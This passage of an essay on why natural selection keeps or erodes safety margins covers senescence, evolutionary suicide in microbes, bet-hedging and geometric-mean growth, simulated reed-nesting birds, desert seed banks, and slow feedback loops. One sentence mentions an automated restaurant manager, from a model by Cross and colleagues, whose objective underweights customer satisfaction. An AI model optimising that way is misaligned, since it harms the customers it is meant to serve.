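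Williams's process is an instance of the margin claim within the body, because selection trades late-life repair, which it barely protects, for earlier offspring. Medawar's process is more like the loss of vitamin C synthesis, in which a capacity decayed although losing it brought no benefit. Inflammation may be an example of Williams's process. Nesse and colleagues explain that it helps animals survive and reproduce when young, so selection favours it even though it contributes to ageing. They explain limited regeneration in a similar way, since few wild animals live long enough to benefit from a body that could repair itself indefinitely.

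The theory has limits. Some species don't appear to age, and Giaimo notes that other measures of the force of selection don't always fall with age. The theory also doesn't imply that animals in more dangerous places must age faster. *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* points out that extra deaths spread evenly over all ages leave Hamilton's weights unchanged. Suppose a new disease strikes the growing population in the last column, killing animals of every age at the same rate, just high enough to stop the growth. Fewer animals now reach 20, but births at 20 no longer lose value through population growth. The two effects cancel exactly, so the column stays the same. Hamilton also put no limit on population growth, and crowding can change the result if it kills animals of some ages more than others. The weights are therefore better for explaining why selection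 is weak at old ages than for predicting which species will age fastest.

### Breeding once, and dying for a mate

Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to their home rivers. They break down their own muscle and gut to fuel the journey and spawning, then die. Male antechinuses, mouse-sized marsupials from Australia, mate frantically for a few weeks. Their stress hormones rise so high that their immune systems fail, and all the males die before the young are born. These animals use up in one breeding season almost everything that could have kept them alive until the next.

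Whether putting everything into one breeding season raises fitness depends on the chance of surviving to another. If an adult survives from one season to the next with probability $s$, it can expect to breed in $1/(1-s)$ seasons. In a population of constant size, an animal that breeds only once does better if it produces more than $1/(1-s)$ times the offspring of an ordinary season. If half the adults would survive to breed again, it has to produce more than twice as many offspring, but if only one in ten would, an increase of about 11% is enough. A salmon that has swum hundreds of kilometres upstream has a poor chance of reaching the ocean and returning to breed again, so keeping reserves for a second trip would rarely lead to more offspring.

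Competition for mates can have a similar effect in animals that breed many times. Nesse and colleagues cite the peacock's tail, which attracts mates but makes flying harder, and stags' antlers, which take so much energy that stags shed them after mating and regrow them every year. In male primates, testosterone suppresses the immune system and encourages risk-taking, which helps explain why males die younger than females. A male that is less resistant to disease can still have higher fitness if he fathers enough additional young.

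### The comparison with engineering

Engineers can value robustness for its own sake. Nesse and colleagues compare ten kinds of explanation for failure in machines and in bodies, and find that the deepest difference is in the trade-offs. Engineers balance performance, robustness, efficiency, cost, longevity and attractiveness. They argue that natural selection maximizes only gene transmission, routinely to the detriment of health and survival.

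This partly reverses the contrast that makes biology look like a counterexample. An engineer's objective can include survival directly, as when a designer requires a bridge to stand for a century because people will still be crossing it. Natural selection favors survival only as a means, so it does not favor keeping an animal alive at age 20 for its own sake.

The article argues from examples and presents no data, and some of its own cases show that listing an aim may do little to secure it. When Boeing adapted the 737 Max to compete with Airbus, it added a system that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated a stall. The design had no backup sensor, and the company ignored engineers' warnings. Faulty readings then sent aircraft into fatal dives. The article also cites the 2021 collapse of a condominium in Surfside, Florida, which it attributes to delayed maintenance. Robustness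 was presumably among the aims in both cases, but deadlines and immediate expenses took priority. Similarly, the automated restaurant manager in the model by Cross and colleagues had an objective that included customer satisfaction but gave it too little weight.

Selection can also produce very sturdy bodies without favouring sturdiness for its own sake. Nesse and colleagues observe that machines tend to fail completely outside their design conditions, while bodies often keep working in part. Blood pressure, for example, depends on pressure sensors, hormones, kidneys and nerves that partly compensate for one another. Defences such as panic also go off far more often than they need to, because a false alarm wastes a little energy, while missing a predator can permanently end an animal's reproduction. These safeguards use a lot of resources, and selection keeps them where early death would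 lose many offspring. An engineer can protect a safety margin even when its loss would never reduce output or sales, provided that the employer agrees.

### How a winning trait can destroy its population

In the cases so far, selection has favoured genes at the expense of the individuals carrying them. It can also drive an entire population extinct. In what biologists call *evolutionary suicide*, a trait spreads because its carriers do better than their neighbours, and its spread pushes the population below the level it needs to persist.

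Soil microbes show how this could happen. They release enzymes that break dead matter into food, and the food drifts to whichever cells are nearby. Abs, Leman and Ferrière (2020), in *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, let $\varphi$ be the share of its food that a cell invests in making enzyme. In simplified form, the cell's growth rate is

$$(1-\varphi)\,g - d,$$

where $g$ is the growth that the available food would allow and $d$ is the death rate. In a well-mixed site every cell has access to the same food, so $g$ is the same for all of them. A mutant with a slightly lower $\varphi$ always grows faster. As it takes over, the site has less enzyme and therefore less food, but the next mutant with a still lower $\varphi$ has the same advantage. In simulations of a single site, populations generally persisted when $\varphi$ could not mutate. When it could, most of them evolved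 to extinction.

Natural selection can drive a population to sudden extinction. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (Hin and de Roos, 2019) models a predator whose young compete for food with the species they will later eat. The adults help the young by keeping the number of these competitors low. Selection improves one life stage at the expense of the other, until the community abruptly shifts to a state where the competitors take the food and the predators die out. The predators can't reinvade because the other life stage is now too poorly adapted. If the adults also eat their own young, the trade-off settles at a point where the predators survive.

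A theorem covers the simplest case of shared enzymes. Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017), in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, considered a chemostat, a stirred vessel into which fresh nutrient flows while culture flows out at the same rate. A strain has to grow fast enough to replace the cells that wash away. Cooperators, with density $X_1$, put a share $q$ of their food into growth and the rest into an enzyme that everyone needs in order to eat. Cheaters, with density $X_2$, put everything into growth. If $F$ is the growth rate that the digested food allows and $D$ is the rate of washing out, then

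$$\frac{dX_1}{dt} = X_1(qF - D), \qquad \frac{dX_2}{dt} = X_2(F - D).$$

It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{X_1}{X_2} = -(1-q)F.$$

The ratio of cooperators to cheaters therefore falls whenever there is any digested food. Eventually too few cooperators remain to make the enzyme, and both types wash out. Schuster and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the vessel starts with any cheaters, even if the flow and the nutrient supply vary within fixed limits. Cooperators alone can last indefinitely under suitable conditions if they start with enough enzyme or digested food.

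In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) carried out the experiment with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common bacterium. The bacteria's only food was gelatin, which they can't absorb until they have released enzymes to digest it. The cheaters were mutants that lack the gene *lasR*, so they can't respond to the chemical signal that switches on enzyme production in dense cultures. The mutants hardly grew in gelatin on their own, but when mixed with normal cells in an ordinary flask, they rose from 1% of the population to 4.3% in 36 hours.

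For the main test, the team let cultures grow in the chemostat and then turned on the flow, which replaced about 12% of the volume every hour for eight days. Two cultures that began with only normal cells settled at an optical density (a measure of how strongly a culture blocks light) of about 0.30. Of four others that began with 10% cheaters, three fell below the detection limit and one ended at about 0.05. In the three that collapsed, cheaters, which don't make the enzyme, rose to about 80% of the population and then levelled off. In the model, their share levels off because sparse cooperators stop making the enzyme, so cheating no longer brings an advantage, but by then neither type can grow fast enough to replace the cells that the flow washes out.

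The surviving culture probably survived because of mutations, perhaps including one that made cooperators grow faster, although Lynn and colleagues didn't confirm this. In the two cultures without added cheaters, new mutants that made no enzyme made up 3% of one and 5% of the other by the end. If the theorem applies to these cultures, they would also have collapsed given more time.

The bacteria need the enzyme all the time, whereas a margin is a shared reserve for rare emergencies. If selection within a well-mixed population can remove something that every member constantly depends on, it should be able to remove such a reserve at least as easily.

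How often this happens in the wild is less clear. Lynn and colleagues note that very few experiments have directly shown a collapse, and Nguyen and Vural (2021), in *Extinction in complex communities as driven by adaptive dynamics*, describe extinctions caused by adaptation as rare. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists traits that may benefit organisms while raising their species' risk of extinction, including large body size in mammals, self-fertilization in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. Competition for mates might do the same where males injure females. *Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral* (2018) reports that soil bacteria can acidify their surroundings until they die out. But that could happen even if all the bacteria were identical, so by itself it is not evidence that a winning variant destroyed the rest.

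### When relatives and groups protect a shared margin

Bacteria that release useful enzymes are common, so something must often prevent the collapse. One explanation is kin selection. A trait that reduces its carrier's own reproduction can still spread if the benefit to relatives, multiplied by how closely related they are, exceeds the carrier's loss. This is why parents of many species take great risks for their young. In soil, neighbouring cells often descend from the same recent ancestor, so much of the food released by a cell's enzyme goes to cells with the same enzyme gene.

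Space can provide this protection even when cells can't recognize relatives. Abs and colleagues extended their model to a grid of 100 tiny sites. New cells can move to a neighbouring site if it is empty or if a small disturbance has just killed everything in it, so different strains seldom share a site. A strain that makes little enzyme has less food in its site, so it grows poorly and sends fewer cells to other sites. When food diffuses slowly between sites, cells evolve to invest about 20% of it in enzyme. When food diffuses a hundred times faster, they evolve to invest about 2%. If diffusion is faster still, selection favours less enzyme at every level of investment, as it does in the stirred vessel. Cheaters also win if migrating cells mix within sites.

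Cooperators have other defences against cheaters. Some *P. aeruginosa* strains poison them with cyanide, and some bacteria keep more of the food they digest for themselves. Lynn and colleagues suggest that the constant flow in their experiment may have diluted any such poison, and that starting with 10% cheaters may have overwhelmed defences that work when cheaters are rare. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that selection can destroy something the whole population needs, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in soil or in an infected lung.

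These mechanisms protect a shared margin only as far as its benefits stay with relatives, or with groups that can recolonize places where others have failed. They do little for capacity whose benefits spread across a whole species. For example, sexual reproduction mixes genes and may help a species adapt to new diseases, but a female that reproduces asexually can avoid producing sons, so her descendants could replace the sexual members of the species long before they meet a disease they can't resist. After that, only the extinction of whole lineages could select against the change.

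## When rare deadly events are punished and when they are not

Whether selection keeps a reserve against a rare danger depends on how many generations pass between disasters, how many of those without the reserve die in each one, and whether they all face the danger at once.

### Why one bad generation can undo many good ones

Offspring also reproduce, so growth multiplies across generations. A type that doubles ten times in a row has 1,024 descendants for every founder. If a drought then kills 999 of every 1,000, the type is back to about its original size, and if the drought kills them all, the type goes extinct no matter how much it grew before.

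Biologists therefore distinguish two averages. *Arithmetic mean growth* is the ordinary average, which adds the growth factors and divides by their number. *Geometric mean growth* multiplies the factors and takes the root, so a single zero reduces it to zero. A population that doubles in one generation and halves in the next has an arithmetic mean of 1.25 and a geometric mean of 1, and it ends at the size it started with. If a type grows by a factor $g$ in ordinary generations and $b$ in disasters, and disasters come with probability $p$, the two averages are

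$$A = (1-p)\,g + p\,b, \qquad G = g^{\,1-p}\, b^{\,p}.$$

The table compares a lean type that has lost a safety margin with a padded type that has kept it. It assumes that a disaster strikes one generation in 20 and hits every carrier.

| | Lean | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in an ordinary generation | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Growth in a disaster | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic mean growth | 1.050 | 1.038 |
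| Geometric mean growth | 0.976 | 1.036 |
| Size after 19 ordinary generations and one disaster, starting from 100 | 61 | 202 |

The lean type has the higher arithmetic mean, but in the long run it shrinks by about 2.4% a generation, while the padded type grows by about 3.6%.

A type can die out even when its average growth is above 1. Okabe and Yoshimura (2022), in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, warn that multiplication alone doesn't explain this, because the expected product of independent growth factors is just the product of their arithmetic means. The lean population's expected size after 200 generations is about 17,000 times its starting size, but fewer than one run in a hundred gets that far. Those runs had at most three disasters, when ten would be normal, and they grow large enough to pull up the average. A run with ten disasters finishes at less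 than 1% of its original size. Okabe and Yoshimura find an argument from Lewontin and Cohen most convincing, which showed that a population with a geometric mean growth below 1 almost certainly vanishes in the long run, whatever its expected size.

A common shortcut estimates the geometric mean from the arithmetic mean $A$ and the variance of growth $\sigma^2$:

$$G \approx A\, e^{-\sigma^2/(2A^2)}.$$

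The shortcut gives 1.036 for the padded type, which is correct to three decimal places. It gives 1.028 for the lean type, so a population that is dying out would appear to be growing. The shortcut is accurate when growth stays close to its average, but not when a rare event kills nine-tenths of a population. Such events are the usual reason for having a margin.

### When padding is worth its price

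The padded type doesn't win at every disaster rate. Setting the two geometric means equal gives

$$(1-p)\ln\frac{1.10}{1.05} = p\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1},$$

so $p \approx 0.0219$, or about one generation in 46. If disasters are rarer than that, the lean type grows faster even after counting them in full.

*Bet-hedging* means accepting lower average success in exchange for success that varies less from one generation to the next. In *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019) complain that biologists often apply the word to any cautious behaviour. If caution also raises an individual's average success, it is the best choice for that individual, and long-run growth isn't needed to explain it. In *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*,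 Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018) call this kind of caution *insurance*. For example, a small bird in winter has to be light enough to dodge predators by day but needs fat to burn at night, so it stores more fat when temperatures vary more.

The same padding can be insurance, a bet-hedge or a waste, depending on how often disasters come.

| Frequency of disasters | Higher arithmetic mean | Higher geometric mean | What the padding is |
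|---|---|---|---|
| More often than one generation in 15 | Padded | Padded | Insurance |
| Between one in 15 and one in 46 | Lean | Padded | Bet-hedging |
| Less often than one in 46 | Lean | Lean | An unprotected margin |

The middle row matters most for the objection from biology. In that case, selection over many generations would keep the padding as long as the disasters strike everyone at once and don't take too long to arrive, while an optimizer that maximized the arithmetic mean would remove it.

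### When the disaster comes too late

Now suppose the disaster kills every lean carrier. The lean type's geometric mean is then zero, even if the disaster strikes only once in a million generations, so by the long-run rule the padded type should always win.

But until the first disaster, the lean type grows faster. The ratio of lean to padded individuals rises by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 4.8%, every generation. For the lean type to go from 0.1% of the population to 99.9%, this ratio has to grow about a millionfold, which takes 297 generations. If disasters come once in 1,000 generations on average, the chance that none happens in those 297 generations is about 74%.

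The disaster then kills 99.9% of the population. A population of 5,000 would have about five padded individuals when it struck. If the disaster came after another 150 calm generations, the padded share would have fallen to one in a million, so the population would probably contain no padded individuals and nobody would survive. This is a delayed form of evolutionary suicide, because selection removes the margin before the disaster in which it would have saved the population.

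A geometric mean describes a long run that includes many disasters, so it is of little use for a population that has not yet had its first one. *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* makes a related point about organisms that switch between strategies at random. Evolution should favour the switching rule with the highest geometric mean in an infinite population, but selection in a finite one may be too weak to produce the best rule for rare conditions.

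### Independent accidents and shared shocks

So far every disaster has been a *shared shock*, an event that strikes all carriers of a type at once. Suppose instead that each individual runs its own 5% risk of an accident in each generation, with the same effects as before. In a large population, about 5% of the lean carriers then have an accident every time, and the type as a whole grows by

$$0.95 \times 1.10 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 1.05.$$

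The lean type has no disastrous generations, only a steady loss that its faster growth outweighs. The padded type grows by a factor of 1.0375, so the lean type wins. It would win even if the accident always killed lean carriers, because it would still grow by a factor of 1.045. Selection would then favour the lean type even though its members regularly died in ways that padding would usually have prevented.

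An individual's risk is the same in both cases, but a different type gains in each. Over 100 generations, the lean type gains on the padded type by a factor of about 3.3 if accidents are independent, while the padded type gains on the lean type by a factor of nearly 400 if there are five shared disasters. The survivors of a type can make up for its casualties in the same generation when accidents are independent, but a shared disaster leaves few or no survivors to do so.

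*A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision*, which concerns a small worm's developmental choice, treats deadly risks as gambles. A decision that risks an individual's death can be a good one if the possible gain is large enough. But if the whole population faces the same risk, a decision that could wipe it out is never optimal, however large the gain. The paper adds that real risks fall between these extremes, because members of a population have similar but not identical luck.

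Haaland and Botero (2019), in *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes*, give a formula for the cases in between. Let $s$ be the share of the population that a disaster hits. Survivors and casualties average out by adding within a generation, and the generations then multiply:

$$W = g^{\,1-p}\,\bigl[(1-s)\,g + s\,b\bigr]^{p}.$$

The disaster happens once in 20 generations and kills every lean carrier it hits. By this formula, the padded type grows faster only if the disaster hits more than about two-thirds of the population. If it hits half, the lean type grows faster, even though each disaster kills half of the lean carriers.

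Repeated chances within one lifetime have a similar effect. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen model a safe option that always yields 1.8 and a risky one that yields 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability, for an average of 2. If everyone faces the same conditions and chooses only once before reproducing, the safe option has a much higher geometric mean. If the yields of several choices add up before the animal reproduces, good and bad luck partly cancel out. At five choices the two options are about equal, and beyond that the risky one has the higher geometric mean. An animal searching for food makes many such choices, so it can take risks that would be ruinous in a decision it makes only once, such as when to breed.

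### Birds in the reeds

Haaland and Botero tested these ideas in a simulation of birds that nest in reeds beside a river. Nesting higher gives a safety margin against floods, which destroy nests below the waterline, but predators take more chicks from higher nests. Nest height $z$ runs from 0 at the ground to 1 at the top of the reeds, and a flood always rises to 0.4. The success of a nest that isn't flooded is proportional to $1-z$. With a maximum of five chicks per nest, a bird that nests on the ground raises five in a dry season and none in a flood, while a bird that nests at 0.4 raises three in either case.

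Each run began with 5,000 asexual birds with random nest heights. Birds lived for one year and made $n$ nesting attempts. Floods came with probability $p$, and each nest had an independent chance $s$ of being exposed. Chicks inherited their parent's nest height, with a 0.1% chance of a mutation, which usually shifted it slightly. If more than 5,000 chicks survived, the simulation removed the excess at random. Haaland and Botero ran every combination of settings 100 times, for 2,000 generations each.

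Almost every surviving population evolved to nest either on the ground or just above the waterline. Heights in between do badly because a nest at 0.2, for example, is more exposed to predators than one on the ground and drowns in the same floods. Populations evolved high nesting where floods were frequent, most of the population was hit, and birds had few nesting attempts to make up for a loss, and low nesting where floods hit fewer nests or birds made several attempts in a lifetime.

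The formula for partial shocks gives the share of low nests that a flood must destroy for high nesting to grow faster. For birds that nest once and face a flood every fourth year, the flood must destroy more than about 87% of low nests. If floods come once in 20 years, even destroying 99.9% of them is not enough. This calculation assumes that the survivors can always rebuild the population, but they may fail to do so if the population is small.

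Many populations died out when floods hit every nest. One way this happened was when birds had one or two nesting attempts per lifetime and floods came about once in 20 years. As in the lean and padded example, low-nesting mutants spread during the long dry intervals because they lost fewer chicks, but here too few high nesters remained to keep the population going when the next flood came.

Birds that could nest more than three times a year died out more often when floods were more frequent. A single flood did them little harm because they could nest again, so they evolved to nest on the ground. Eventually, several floods in one season destroyed every attempt. If each of five attempts has a one-in-four chance of a flood that reaches every nest, all five fail about once in 1,024 years. Selection has time to remove any safety margin in nest height between such years, and most of these populations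 would be gone within 2,000 years.

Haaland and Botero then suddenly made the floods worse for the surviving populations. High nesters were unaffected when floods became more frequent or more widespread, but they were highly vulnerable when the water rose by another 0.1, because selection had kept hardly any more height than past floods required. For low nesters, higher water made no difference, because a flood already destroyed every nest it hit. More frequent or more widespread floods could wipe them out, since selection began to favour high nests but small mutations could not raise the nests in time. Each step up from the ground means fewer chicks and brings no protection until the nest clears the water. Below the waterline, each step down means more chicks as long as the weather stays dry, so height is much easier to lose than to regain.

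Where floods had been rare and total, more frequent floods made extinction much less likely, because low nesters no longer had time to take over between them.

The simulation is deliberately simple, but its main pattern held in several other versions. When the height of floods varied, high nesters evolved to build a little higher. When floods could kill adults as well as chicks, high nesting evolved more often. When adults lived for years and floods killed only chicks, high and low nesters could coexist, and these mixed populations coped better with change.

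The effect of faster evolution is less clear. Haaland and Botero argue that it usually makes adaptation to rare extremes harder, because competition can eliminate the cautious type during a calm spell. This fits the claim that a more capable optimizer uses up a margin sooner. But extinction was less common in a version where a single mutation could carry a lineage from the ground to above the waterline. A fast optimizer can therefore lose a margin quickly but also rebuild it quickly if there are survivors.

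### Seeds that wait in the desert

The best field evidence for bet-hedging comes from annual plants in the Sonoran Desert. They sprout with the autumn and winter rains, set seed in spring and die before summer, so only their seeds survive to the next year. If every seed of a type sprouted in the same autumn and the rains then failed, the type would die out. Seeds that stay dormant in wet soil protect the type against such a drought, but they may miss a good year or die in the ground.

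Birds that nest high protect every nest a little, which biologists call conservative bet-hedging. Plants with dormant seeds spread their offspring over several years, which is diversifying bet-hedging. A drought still hits every seedling of that year, but it spares the seeds of the same type that are still dormant.

Researchers have followed winter annuals on Tumamoc Hill in Tucson, Arizona, since 1982, mapping individual seedlings after each rain and sifting soil samples for seeds that stayed dormant. *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* (Gremer, Kimball and Venable, 2016) reports that the average share of seeds sprouting each year ranges from 9% to 69% among 12 species. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* (Cuello, Gremer and colleagues, 2019) gives the yearly survival of dormant seeds for ten species.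 Together, these figures show how much of a species' seed stock would remain after a year in which every seedling died without reproducing.

| Species | Seeds that sprout in a year | Yearly survival of dormant seeds | Stock left after a total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evax multicaulis* | 9% | 83% | 75% |
| *Schismus barbatus* | 19% | 51% | 41% |
| *Pectocarya recurvata* | 43% | 63% | 36% |
| *Erodium cicutarium* | 66% | 43% | 15% |
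| *Monoptilon bellioides* | 67% | 27% | 9% |

*Evax* could lose its seedlings several years in a row and still have many seeds in reserve. *Monoptilon* keeps far fewer, and its dormant seeds are the least likely to survive. Across the ten species, Cuello and colleagues found that species hold back more seeds when their dormant seeds survive better, when dry years are more likely to prevent reproduction, and when wet years increase their yield more. The Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* summarizes a similar result from 21 years of data, in which the species whose success varies most from year to year have the lowest germination fractions.

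So there is evidence of protection here besides the existence of the reserve. Both research teams also tried to predict the reserve's size. They used decades of data on yield, seed survival and competition to find the germination fraction that no mutant with a different fraction could displace. Gremer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and observed fractions. Cuello and colleagues, who modelled yield from rainfall, explained 69% of the variance in observed fractions.

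Part of the year-to-year variation in sprouting is a response to cues rather than a hedge. In all 12 species, more seeds tended to sprout in years that turned out well. In nine of them, a type with the observed variation could invade a population that sprouted the same fraction of its seeds every year. But in every species, a hypothetical plant that always predicted the year correctly would have done better than the real ones. Because the cues are imperfect, there is still a reason to hold some seeds back.

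This evidence comes from about a dozen species at one site. Competition can also favour delayed germination even where every year is alike, because a seed that waits may avoid a crowd, so bet-hedging may not explain all of the dormancy. Both models tended to predict more germination than actually occurs, so the plants seem more cautious than 30 years of weather records would justify. Gremer and colleagues suggest that the plants may have adapted to variation too rare to appear in those records. That is plausible, but they also mention that genetic or physiological constraints may keep the plants from reaching the best germination fraction. Until someone can separate these explanations, we can't tell whether selection maintains the extra dormancy as protection against rare bad years or has been unable to remove it.

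### Long-run growth and survival

*Beyond the (geometric) mean* (Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich, 2024) describes the classical rule that bet-hedging should evolve if and only if it has the higher geometric mean. The paper's models, which include chance, undermine that rule. The geometric mean is also an unreliable guide to which populations last longest, even though it falls to zero when a type can be wiped out.

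Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that start with 100 individuals and grow by one of two factors each generation, depending on the environment. The simulations count whole individuals, each with a random number of offspring, so a population can reach zero. The team ran each case at least 10,000 times and counted how many populations survived.

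Some results support the usual view. When the arithmetic mean stayed at 1.005 and the geometric mean fell, survival also fell. In another case, survival was highest when parents divided their offspring between a steady but poor habitat, with growth of 0.98, and a risky one, with growth of 1.2 in two generations out of three and 0.7 in the third.

The trouble appeared in populations that were already shrinking. Okabe and colleagues compared three with the same geometric mean, about 0.775, but different swings. One switched at random between 0.8 and 0.75, another between 0.6 and 1.0, and the last between 0.5 and 1.2. After 15 generations, the last had the most survivors. A steadily shrinking population is certain to disappear soon, but a run of good luck may keep one with large swings going for a while. A slightly higher geometric mean may not make up for the lack of such swings.

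They also revisited a textbook example of bet-hedging, in which good and bad years are equally likely. A bad-year specialist's population is multiplied by 0.6 in good years and 1.0 in bad ones, and a bet-hedger's by 0.8 and 0.79. The bet-hedger has the higher geometric mean, 0.795 against 0.775, and it survived more often for the first 30 generations, but after 40 generations the specialist was ahead. The effect is tiny and took a million runs to confirm. At these growth rates, little more than 1% of populations of either type can survive to generation 40, so the reversal only shows which of two nearly extinct types lasts slightly longer. The simulations also left out populations with a geometric mean above 1 and competition between types. The results refute the idea that a higher geometric mean always brings better survival, but they give little reason to doubt that bet-hedging helps healthy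 populations.

For growing populations, the earlier paper by Okabe and Yoshimura points the other way. They calculate the probability that a population falls below some small size after a long time, and find that it depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the logarithm of growth (and so the logarithm of the geometric mean) and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. A higher ratio means better survival. If $\mu$ is positive, smaller swings raise the ratio. If $\mu$ is negative, *larger* swings raise it by bringing it closer to zero, which explains why the shrinking populations did better with them.

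Okabe and Yoshimura apply this to a cabbage butterfly that lays its eggs in two habitats. In the better one, the population multiplies by 5 in two generations out of three, but grazing cattle cut that factor to 0.005 in the third. In the poorer one, the factor is always 0.7. Laying all the eggs in the better habitat gives the highest arithmetic mean, but the population would shrink by half each generation in the long run. The geometric mean is highest with 62% of the eggs there, and survival is most likely with a more cautious 41%. The population would die out in either habitat alone but can persist by using both.

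The same gap appears between the lean and padded types if shared disasters come once in 60 generations and leave a tenth of the lean carriers alive, as at first. The lean type's geometric mean is then 1.057 and the padded type's is 1.045, so selection in a large population favours the lean type in the long run. But $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.18 for the lean type and 1.27 for the padded one. Two disasters in quick succession would reduce 100 lean individuals to one and 100 padded individuals to 64. In this range, selection replaces a safer type with a more fragile one, even though the long-run growth it favours fully includes the effect of the disasters.

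## What a population and many generations add

In the simulated reed beds, a flood could destroy every low nest without ending the population, provided that enough birds nested higher. A country with a single power grid has no such backup if the grid collapses. The fact that natural selection acts on populations over many generations might therefore explain the margins of living things in three ways. A population can survive failures because copies remain, deaths give slow feedback that is hard to fake, and selection may be too weak to remove small margins.

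### Failures and the copies that remain

Suppose one animal in a population of 10,000 has a mutation that makes its kidneys too small, and it dies young. The population loses 0.01% of its members, and the other 9,999 still have kidneys of the old size. Over many generations, selection can act on thousands of such reductions, and any harm falls only on the animals that carry them.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, lists what evolution needs: things that replicate, variation among them, and selection. If offspring didn't resemble their parents, the advantage that helped the parents survive would be lost when they died. To survive individual failures, a population also needs many members that don't all fail together.

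A national power grid meets none of these conditions. It is a single system with no offspring, it runs in one configuration at a time, and a collapse can affect everyone connected to it. Its operators can study blackouts abroad, but that is people learning rather than selection among grids. An operator can select among transformers, though, because it may own thousands of them and can keep reordering the models that last longest.

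Because a population can survive the failure of some of its members, selection can shrink a safety margin as well as preserve it. The margin can shrink until any further reduction would do more harm than good, as it did for the birds that nested barely above past floods.

### Outer and inner loops

Branwen writes mainly about how slow and fast learning work together. In many systems, an *outer loop* such as death, bankruptcy or reproduction acts on final results, while an *inner loop* learns much faster from substitute signals. If those signals are misleading, the inner loop can go badly wrong. The outer loop then removes the systems in which this happened, and the survivors' way of learning spreads.

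One of Branwen's examples is a group of DeepMind programs that learned to play capture the flag in a video game. During matches, each program learned from points it earned for actions such as taking flags and attacking opponents. A program could collect many points and still lose, so an outer loop selected programs by whether they won. After each set of matches, it replaced weaker members of a population of 30 with mutated copies of stronger ones. The mutations could change how much each kind of point counted in a program's training.

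Animals also have inner loops. The mice whose intestines grew more capacity to handle sugar on a richer diet changed within their own lifetimes, following developmental rules that selection had shaped over many generations.

The outer loop is slow because a death contains so little information. Branwen imagines running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions of decisions before it fails, and no one can tell from the bankruptcy alone whether the cause was the wrong accountant, too little research, a new regulation or a war.

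If 5% of animals die in some hazard, learning whether a particular animal died gives only about 0.29 bits of information on average, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Thousands of the animal's traits may have contributed to the outcome. If one trait raises the risk of death from 5% to 6%, an observer would need about 4,200 animals with the trait and 4,200 without it to distinguish that difference from chance with reasonable confidence (two standard errors). A large population can supply that many in a single generation. If 50 national grids faced the same risks each year, half of them with the trait, the same comparison would take about 170 years.

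Sexual reproduction makes selection through deaths more efficient. It shuffles genes into new combinations, so a harmful variant appears alongside many different sets of other genes, and selection can act on many traits at once within one population.

Faster learners get more from each trial by tracing results back to their causes. One simple program learned the video game Pong by marking every move in a won game as good and every move in a lost game as bad, and it needed roughly 200,000 games to become slightly better than its opponent. A method called PILCO, which builds a model of its surroundings and plans with it, can learn to balance a pole in as few as ten attempts. Standard methods without such a model may struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO takes so much computation that it is impractical for problems much harder than balancing a pole.

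Branwen also doubts that traditions are as well adapted as some scholars of culture believe. Farmers get regular feedback on whether a practice works, and they may starve if it doesn't, so farming methods tend to be fairly good. Healers see patients who would often have recovered anyway, and most traditional remedies don't work. Whole cultures rarely die out, and when one does, any particular belief about herbs has little to do with it.

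Feedback from deaths is therefore reliable only in a narrow sense. It reflects only dangers that have occurred, and in natural selection survival matters only as a means to reproduction. The feedback can also come too late. A manager can sell a spare transformer this week, and the storm that would have shown the sale to be a mistake may be 30 years away. If an inner loop removes margins faster than the outer loop eliminates systems that lack them, the outer loop can only select among systems that have already lost their margins.

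### Savings too small for selection

Chance also affects which types spread. An animal with a slightly better design may be struck by lightning, and one with a slightly worse design may happen to find an unusually safe nest. Such accidents randomly change how common each type is, which biologists call *genetic drift*. Drift is stronger in small populations, where accidents are less likely to average out.

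The *effective population size*, $N_e$, is the size of an idealized population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. It is usually far smaller than the number of living individuals, partly because past population crashes have a lasting effect. When a mutation changes fitness by a fraction $s$ much smaller than $1/N_e$, its fate depends mostly on drift. This limit is known as the *drift barrier* (Ilker and Hinczewski, 2018, *Modeling the growth of organisms validates a general relation between metabolic costs*).

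A standard formula shows how sharp the barrier is. In an idealized population whose members carry one copy of each gene, a new mutation with a small advantage $s$ eventually replaces the old version

$$R = \frac{2N_e s}{1-e^{-2N_e s}}$$

times as often as a mutation with no effect. The table applies the formula to a change of one part in a million.

| | $N_e$ = 10,000 | $N_e$ = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
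| Drift barrier, $1/N_e$ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| *R* for a saving of one in a million | 1.01 | 200 |
| *R* for an added expense of one in a million | 0.99 | Practically 0 |

In the small population, a mutation that saves a millionth of an animal's resources is only 1% more likely to spread to every animal than one that saves nothing, and a mutation that wastes a millionth is almost as likely to do so. In the large population, a mutation that saves this much has a big advantage, and one that wastes this much almost never spreads to every animal.

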